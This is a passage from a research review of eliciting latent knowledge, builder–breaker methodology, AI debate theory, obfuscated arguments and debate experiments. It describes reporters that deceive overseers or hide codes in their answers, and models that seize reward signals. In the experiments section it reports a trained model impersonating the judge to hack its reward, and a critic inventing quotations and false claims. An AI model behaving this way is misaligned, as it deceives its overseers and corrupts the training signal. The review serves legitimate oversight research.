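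where λ sets the size of the penalty. The errors are equal, so the simpler reporter wins. This looks promising, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a direct translator needs only rules of translation. But the length of those rules depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Say that the human simulator has a complexity of 1,000, and the direct translator has 50 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and people's. With 10 layers the direct translator has 500 and wins, but with 30 it has 1,500 and loses.

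Another penalty favours reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculations. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, whereas the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the video will reveal it. The breaker's counterexample is a very competent robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. In this case the human simulator can answer before the direct translator, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

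Christiano and colleagues restrict what counts as a win for the breaker so that the game doesn't become a dispute about what knowledge means. The model must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. A missing diamond easily meets these conditions, but a borderline case of "tampering" might not.

None of their proposals worked in the worst case. At first they thought the main difficulty was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator. By the end, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

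### The prize contest

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required anyone who entered after ARC had posted a new counterexample to answer that one and all the earlier ones. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

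To win a prize, a proposal had to answer every counterexample known at the time, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC published a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. A direct translator's answers contain information about what really happened, so they might help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. Proposals that failed in this way could earn only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the code by limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter could still make up details that nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon, and hide its code in those. This second counterexample works only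 if such codes are easy to compute. ARC considered that an extra pessimistic assumption, so these entrants won prizes.

Another winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, making only a small change each time. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system that becomes honest early in training to stay honest, since this takes only small updates. But a predictor might develop a new way of making predictions that has little influence on its output at first. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler than adding another direct translator. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

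The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. A few contained ideas or counterexamples it had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This may mean that ARC had covered the obvious approaches well, or that people who had all read the same report came up with similar ideas. ARC's later work on the problem turned to mathematics and included a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence.

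### Simple models and plausible stories

Many people object that no real network would simulate atoms or reason with a tidy Bayes net. Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier, but expects powerful ones to take many of the same steps, such as deduction and updating on evidence. He has not seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a network is complicated. People are more likely to understand some part of a bigger, messier network, but less likely to understand every part. The ELK report makes the stricter point that a predictor *could* use a Bayes net, so a worst-case method has to work if it does.

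That is a good reason to doubt that a method works in general, but a poor guide to how often it would fail. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that real models can be easier to read than the imagined ones. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers knew the right answers and had put in the errors themselves, so their result does not settle whether probes could recover knowledge that no person has.

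Shah liked the method but questioned the word "plausible". He asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Years earlier, people had complained that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Shah thought the later failure story for amplification was mostly a clearer statement of the same complaint, and he wanted to know what had changed.

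Christiano's answer shows that his low bar for a plausible failure story did not by itself settle his view of amplification. He thought he had always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail, but until the middle of 2017 he still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. His view changed as he worked through examples and saw more clearly what a safe method would have to do.

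Shah also noticed that one story seems to defeat every algorithm. In this story, the designers fail to consider some situation, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the situation arises. Christiano treats this as only the start of a story. He wants to know what the rule is, why it would lead the model to kill people, and whether training would produce that model rather than one that does better on the training data. Since nobody can specify an entire model, he adds a limited number of details and then makes a judgement. Shah accepted this but didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions.

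According to *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Christiano's post and the ELK report both describe the general loop but lack detail about the steps. The missing detail matters more when researchers use the method to pass or fail a proposal than when they use it to get ideas, because two careful people could reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal. When they only want ideas, a story that one of them finds far-fetched may still suggest an improvement to the other.

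### What surviving the breaker is worth

Wei Dai's worry about cryptography applies even to a scheme that has survived every attack anyone can think of. An argument about alignment would also rest on less precise definitions than a security proof does. Koblitz and Menezes, in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, review fifteen years of their own criticisms of such proofs. One recurring problem is a definition of security that leaves something out, such as side channels, which leak information through physical traces like the time a device takes to respond. Other cryptographers have strongly disputed their broader criticism of the field.

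A failure story has an advantage here because the breaker isn't bound by anyone's definitions and can bring up a side channel. Christiano points out that modern cryptography began in much the same way, with people telling stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turning them into formal definitions.

Dai asked what else Christiano would want before letting such an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want much more work before using it anywhere that a failure could be catastrophic. He would prove whichever key properties he could and test the other claims one by one. He would also search for inputs that cause trouble, and make the training conditions as bad as the safety argument's assumptions allow. Much of this is testing that an empirical researcher would ask for, but the safety argument determines what to test.

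### Turner's objection

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* presents the method as a cooperative game in which the builder and the breaker map the same set of proposals, and each guards against a different kind of mistake. Demski also thinks people misread breakers. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule out AI systems seizing control of their own reward signals, just as correct labels can't rule out the human simulator. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are sure AI systems will seize control of their rewards.

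The builder can also argue that a plan will probably work, rather than that it works in the worst case. The breaker then needs counterexamples that are likely enough to matter. Demski imagines a plan that works as long as at least one of several coins comes up heads, and a breaker who objects that they could all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000, which may be too high, but with billions of coins the builder can ignore the objection.

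Alex Turner, commenting on the essay as TurnTrout, complained that the method leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are "exploring a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the example of a network that first learns by imitating data and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. He guessed that such a network would not start out with a detailed model of its own training. If so, the first rewards might make it value diamonds, which might keep it from ever developing an interest in the reward signal. Turner accepted that he could be wrong, but he thought researchers using builder–breaker arguments too often conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work when they could be finding out which training conditions make it work.

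Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and that if a counterexample depends on something testable, the builder can test it next. Turner then agreed that he had been criticising the method as he remembered people practising it, not the ideal version. In practice, builders may give up too early on a proposal that experiments would have rescued, because a breaker can produce a story in an afternoon, while an experiment that answers it may take months.

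The two still disagreed about how much such experiments could settle. Demski admitted to a bias against them because he didn't see how to apply observations of today's systems to much more capable ones with high confidence. He compared this to judging the land beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. He suspected that some part of a large enough network might model the training process from the start, and that training would have to select against it. Turner expected early training to favour simpler features, which would influence everything the network learned later. Demski said he would consider the problem of hidden deceptive goals basically solved if researchers had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out networks that model their own training. As far as he knew, people had tried to make that argument, but nobody had yet succeeded.

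## What has been proved about debate, and under which assumptions?

If researchers search for failure stories and find none, one may still exist. For debate, however, theorists have proved that, under stated assumptions, an honest debater wins or a dishonest one gains nothing by lying. The first proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In much of the work since, researchers have tried to replace them with debaters more like real AI systems.

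### The original theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power.

If H works alone, it can answer only questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If Alice may offer a solution x, H only has to check it. This covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when

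∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some x that H accepts for the question q, whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in this class, there is a judge H for which perfect play leads to the right answer.

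Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰⁰. Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half the same way, and after 200 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge does some subtraction and tests one number for primality, which is quick. But Alice can't give the right total without counting the primes, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁰. Bob needs a similar calculation to know which half is wrong.

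Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds a count of the queries the judge has to make. For essentially the same class of problems, this count grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length only doubles the number of queries.

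The theorem IP = PSPACE covers the same problems without Bob, by having the judge ask a single debater random questions. However, its proof rewrites the judge's rule as a polynomial and evaluates it at values other than true and false, which nobody can do with a human judge. People can only ask the judge questions and see the answers, so theorists model the judge as a black box, or oracle. In *The need to relativise in debate*, Irving argues that a result about oversight should still hold when everyone involved can consult such a box. The two-debater theorem passes this test because its proof uses only H's verdicts, while the single-debater theorem fails. Irving offers the test as a rule of thumb and doesn't think passing it is enough, since a black box that both sides can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines.

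### How people found obfuscated arguments

The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power turned out to matter in practice. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had to do well on a short reasoning test but get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

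Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers made each side state a set of claims and then argue about one of them. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had introduced in *Writeup*. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement, and the copy doesn't know how the argument continued. For human debaters, the researchers replaced the copy with a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

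Even after all these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* (2020) and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their example from formal logic shows how to construct one. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each in a similar way, using new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

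In the physics debates, the dishonest debater chose subclaims that sounded like ones an honest debater might make and that had about an even chance of being true if the overall answer was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

The judge can't just reject long arguments in which every step has to hold, because honest arguments can also take this form. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments that had reached 20 to 30 claims while still far from complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert may find an argument suspicious only because of intuition built by solving many physics problems, which is hard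 to convey to a judge through debate.

This made Barnes and Christiano much less hopeful about debate. They had expected it to make even exponentially large arguments trustworthy, as long as a person could understand each step. They now thought that, if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust little more than arguments that the debaters could write out in full and the judge could check, perhaps with some random sampling. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that can be checked this way MA, and believe it is much smaller than PSPACE. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of a claim even though they could never write out such an argument for it.

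It is not clear how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and Irving thinks later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to stop obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check one by one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses this approach for a task with T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

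With cross-examination, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the task takes time T, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is only a little more. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, no matter how large T is. The debate is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater's work and the judge's are limited in these ways.

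That result assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. In a second version, people may disagree, so each question has some probability of getting a "yes". Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because it is flawed. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her estimate.

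Small errors in such estimates can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires that, for some constant K, changing every probability of a "yes" by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K². If K is close to T, the judge would do better to read everything. Even a small K can require many judgements, because theorists rarely try to keep the other constants low. With the paper's constants and K = 1, settling one objection could take about 20 million human judgements.

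Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this second theorem, with slightly different rules and constants, in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They did so mainly to learn how to use Lean.

The guarantee requires that both debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step, and that a complete argument is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the argument may be too long. An AI may be able to follow a short calculation that people can't, and a version people can follow may be far longer. If its length grew as the cube of the AI's calculation, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion. For a model that writes software, a complete argument would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works before anyone had questioned any of it.

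*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols of the same general kind, which treat human judgement as a black box, but with only one debater. This doesn't contradict Irving's argument, which concerns the whole of PSPACE and doesn't rule out single-debater protocols that cover fewer problems.

### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, answers the question and again divides her argument into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one.

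Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides this subclaim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. After d divisions, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains points when Bob's next set of probabilities, or the human verdict, differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses points when it differs in the other direction. Later rounds count for more, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

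If Alice has built an argument with a flaw she can't find, she also can't tell which of Bob's probabilities are wrong, so Bob can spread his doubt over the whole argument without her gaining from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps a lying Alice's average gains close to zero. This reply needs more computation than Alice's strategy, but not exponentially more as questions get longer. The number of subclaims per round, q, has to stay small because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

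An honest Alice needs two further conditions to be sure of her points. One is provability, which means that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims. Suppose someone replaces z with random answers, each of which is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of choosing such answers,

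P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ·ε.

The smaller ρ is, the more robust the argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. Changing the majority finding would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. The chance of this is at most four times the chance of overturning any one study, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because the errors might never coincide, in which case the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is the sum of the ten individual chances.

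An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, using the probability of one subclaim given the others, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the July 2026 revision as authors.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a proof of 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, but exactly one is false. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither debater can predict which step would fail a check. Checking a step takes a day of expert work, and the judge allows only one check per debate.

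In the original theorem, Bob can compute which step is false. A real Bob has to guess, and he finds it in one debate out of 1,000. If Alice's conclusion were true and all her steps were correct, he would never find a false step. It would take about 3,000 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie.

The guarantee for doubly-efficient debate doesn't apply either, because it requires debaters who can predict the verdict on any step. If Bob could do that, the example would be easy, because he could go through all 1,000 steps himself. Splitting each step into pieces small enough for him to predict might help, but there could be too many pieces to write down. For example, one step might be the claim that a huge number has no factors in a certain range. A fast test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are.

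In prover–estimator debate, Alice might divide the proof into ten parts, divide one of those into ten, and divide one of those into ten again to reach a single step. Bob starts by saying that the conclusion is false. He then says that exactly one of the ten parts is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each part a 10 per cent chance. If he instead treated the parts as independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, which would contradict his first answer and earn Alice points. After two more rounds of answering the same way, he gives each step a 0.1 per cent chance of being false.

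Now Alice has to say that Bob is wrong about the step she has chosen. If she says that his 99.9 per cent for its truth is too low, she gains 0.001 points when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false:

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Saying that it is too high also earns her nothing on average. Bob has defeated the argument without locating the flaw.

The problem arises when Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice can say confidently that he is wrong, but only by 0.001. Suppose instead that she can support the conclusion with 1,000 pieces of evidence, arranged in three levels of ten, where a claim fails only if at least five of the ten claims under it fail. This argument has ρ = 2. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to say that half of the claims directly under it are false. He can spread that doubt more thinly at each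 of the next two levels, but he still has to give each piece of evidence at least a one-in-eight chance of being false.

If the developers set the scoring rule for ρ = 2, a Bob who accepts a true conclusion gives Alice 1/2⁴, or 0.0625 points. Her average score in each case is:

| Alice's argument | Bob's answer | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusion | Accepts the conclusion | 0.0625 |
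| True conclusion, robust evidence | Denies it | 0.125 |
| True conclusion, 1,000 necessary steps | Denies it | 0.001 |
| False conclusion, one hidden false step | Denies it | 0 |

Bob loses points by denying a conclusion with robust evidence, so he does better to accept it. But he gives up only 0.001 points by denying the honest 1,000-step proof, compared with 0.0625 by accepting it, so he will deny it, and Alice will earn almost as little as if she had lied. If the developers set the rule for ρ = 10 instead, Bob would do better to accept the proof. But an honest Alice would then earn only 1/10⁴, or 0.0001 points, which is an even weaker signal than checking steps at random.

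Barnes and Christiano asked how a judge could tell an honest argument of this kind from an obfuscated one. Prover–estimator debate rejects both. This is safer than accepting both, but a model trained this way may get no credit for correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could ask for computer-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use debate for questions of evidence. It is still unknown whether most important questions have stable arguments.

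A researcher could try to make any argument stable by adding evidence. Irving says that the protocol needs compactness and provability as well as stability. Compactness means that the argument doesn't become too large to explore. Provability is required partly to rule out a mathematical trick that turns a problem into polynomials so that any mistake shows up in many places at once. The trick creates plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might not know how to answer the new questions.

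### From equilibrium to training

The theorems describe a game, and developers would have to train models to play it well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei listed this as a separate hope in 2018. They hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and that gradient descent could get close to such an equilibrium. They also saw that training might cycle, because both models could become honest and lose the ability to rebut lies, after which one could win by lying again.

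The 2025 paper proves its result for a different equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. If this equilibrium holds to a close enough approximation, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. With ρ = 2 and three levels, as in the example, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy requires both provability and stability on all but about one question in 1,600.

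The order of moves helps the overseer because Bob can adapt to whatever Alice does. If the developers stop training Bob while Alice keeps learning, she can look for his weaknesses, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

Ordinary training might not find this reply. The proof shows only that a small enough Bob exists. It constructs his strategy by gradient descent, but each step compares his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. The authors say that nobody can run this procedure.

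They also suggest using Alice's average score to check whether training has succeeded. In the example, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 0.0625, while one who is right 80 per cent of the time can earn at most 0.05, plus a small error term. But the upper limit holds only if Bob plays well. A poorly trained Bob could let a dishonest Alice score highly, so developers can rely on a high score only if they have separate evidence that Bob plays well.

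Even at a perfect equilibrium, the guarantee is an average over questions like those used in training, so it takes a maximum over Alice's strategies but not over inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some average of this kind is necessary. This may be acceptable when the stakes are low, but otherwise a few wrong answers could be disastrous if Alice can choose when to give them.

### What the judge and the debaters know

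In all of these theorems, human judgement defines the right answer to the simplest questions. The 2023 paper allows for random disagreement between people, but if most people make the same mistake, that mistake counts as the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work if the judge were wrong about a limited set of questions, as the reviewer with ten blind spots is.

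Irving separates the problem into two questions for developers. The first is whether the result would be safe, even with some errors, if people judged every branch of an argument instead of using debate to save time. The second is whether training through debate produces something close to that result. Systematic human errors can make the result unsafe before debate begins. He gives the example of organisations that plan to use scalable oversight to supervise AI systems doing safety research, where the people judging the research may want to believe that a new safety scheme works. Better debate rules might protect against some errors of this sort, but he considers it a big unsolved issue.

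The debaters must also know much the same things. In the proof for prover–estimator debate, Bob may consult Alice's strategy at every step of his calculation, so he can work out whatever she can. Irving says that in practice this means using the same model, or similar ones, for both roles, and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the material she works from. He accepts that a stronger or very different Alice could steer the argument in ways that Bob couldn't counter.

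Some of what a model knows may never enter the debate. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what a model can derive step by step and what it has learned from patterns in data. Debate is designed for the first kind of knowledge, but Christiano's scenario for how debate could fail, in which a model learns physics from videos, depends on the second.

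## What have debate experiments measured, and what does each standard conclude?

Debate experiments test whether a real judge answers questions more accurately after hearing a debate. Researchers choose questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where nobody argues against the model.

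Under the empirical-adequacy standard, debate does well if it beats the baseline on realistic tasks. Under the worst-case standard, it matters more whether the dishonest side had practised winning, knew the judge's weaknesses and faced questions on which a convincing lie exists.

### Debates about a hidden story

Most of the early experiments used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates between humans with human judges, but debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' answers. A year later, Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, and the judge could see only the quoted parts of the story, which were certified as genuine. Michael reports in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy,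 and that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not have this benefit.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with AI debaters. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants improved. However, the AI judge in the consultancy test believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, which exaggerated consultancy's weakness. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, and also trained a Llama model to win debates against itself. Judge accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill, and debate was the only method that showed a significant increase.

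This suggests that practice at winning helps the judge, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to train debaters. But the debaters' advantage came from a text that the experimenters had hidden from the judge, and a genuine quote can often settle a question about a story. A person overseeing a superhuman scientist might have every document and still not understand them. A story is also short enough for both debaters to know all of it, which probably leaves little room for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find.

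In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with no text hidden from the judge. Weaker AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering the questions directly. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from getting the evidence to the judge rather than from helping the judge reason about it.

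### Judges who start out wrong

Later experiments with people hid no information from the judges, who instead lacked expertise or held mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. After debates, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

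*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the largest recent human experiment. The researchers recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological developments that few of them would know much about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. They then chose between two more specific claims, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

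The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. Only the first change was statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only nine points, and with about 100 judges in each group, chance could produce a difference of up to about 14 points. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can change their minds during a debate than that debate leaves them more accurate than consultancy does.

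When the researchers combined the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges, 65.3 per cent of the group decisions were correct. Individual judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all judges in the same sample. A developer could have an overseer act only on confident verdicts, though about one in four of them would still be wrong.

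The debaters didn't know what the judge believed, so this was a mild test of whether debate protects biased judges. An adversary who knew the judge's beliefs could choose arguments to suit them. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win debates, and their ordinary training may have made it easier for them to argue for the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) reports a related effect. An AI with enough practice at arguing for both sides might be just as persuasive when it lies.

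AI judges responded less predictably than people. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false beliefs about the topic. After debate, accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent among copies with the true belief but fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent among those with the false one. Debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising its accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with the false belief. Among the commercial models given no belief, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2.

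A simpler alternative to all these methods is to believe the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 192 people hard questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. They answered 69 per cent correctly, or 73 per cent when they also saw one argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 on its own scored 75 per cent, so people would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it. Always agreeing would stop working as soon as the model had an incentive to give false answers. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates and don't take their results as evidence against such debates.

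### Critics that find real mistakes

Showing the judge everything gives a cleaner test of whether debate helps it reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI solves the problem and argues for its solution, and another copy of it, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker AI then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic, but it does not require the first AI to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

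The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, an average that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected changed little. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards the model for mistakes.

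Elasky and colleagues found that success required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one unsuccessful pair, researchers reviewed the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. Developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

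Five pairs of models are too few to establish the explanation. The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, says that debate helps when the judge's own ability is above some threshold. The original paper found that the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairs would benefit.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, a judge who read only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as one who read the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Someone who wanted a practical tool could drop the later rounds and save money. But in the theorems, those rounds let debaters narrow a large dispute to something a person can check. Either these problems were too simple to need that, or the models couldn't use the extra rounds effectively.

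When the critics erred, they mostly agreed with wrong solutions and seldom invented faults in correct ones. But they weren't trained with a reward for convincing the judge, so the experiment couldn't show how that would affect their honesty.

### Debaters trained to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to the intended use of debate. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that was not itself trained. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who solved a problem and earned a reward equal to the share of eight judge votes that accepted her answer. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's answer before the judge voted and earned the share that rejected it. The model learned from both roles.

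The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement. They also trained a third version on the correct answers, to see how much better a perfect judge would be. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent in the baseline, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45,

or 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The improvement is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

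Performance after the peak matters more in practice, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60 per cent of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers.

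However, this success depended on limiting how long Bob's criticism could be. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They found that limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but such a short criticism can't always explain a subtle mistake.

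Even with the limit, Bob learned to object to nearly everything. The researchers had told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got no reward for agreeing. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. An extra round had not helped in the experiments with untrained debaters.

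In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob improved slowly, even though another version that only had to classify the solutions learned to do so well. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, but here a debater that could recognise the truth still had trouble getting the judge to accept it.

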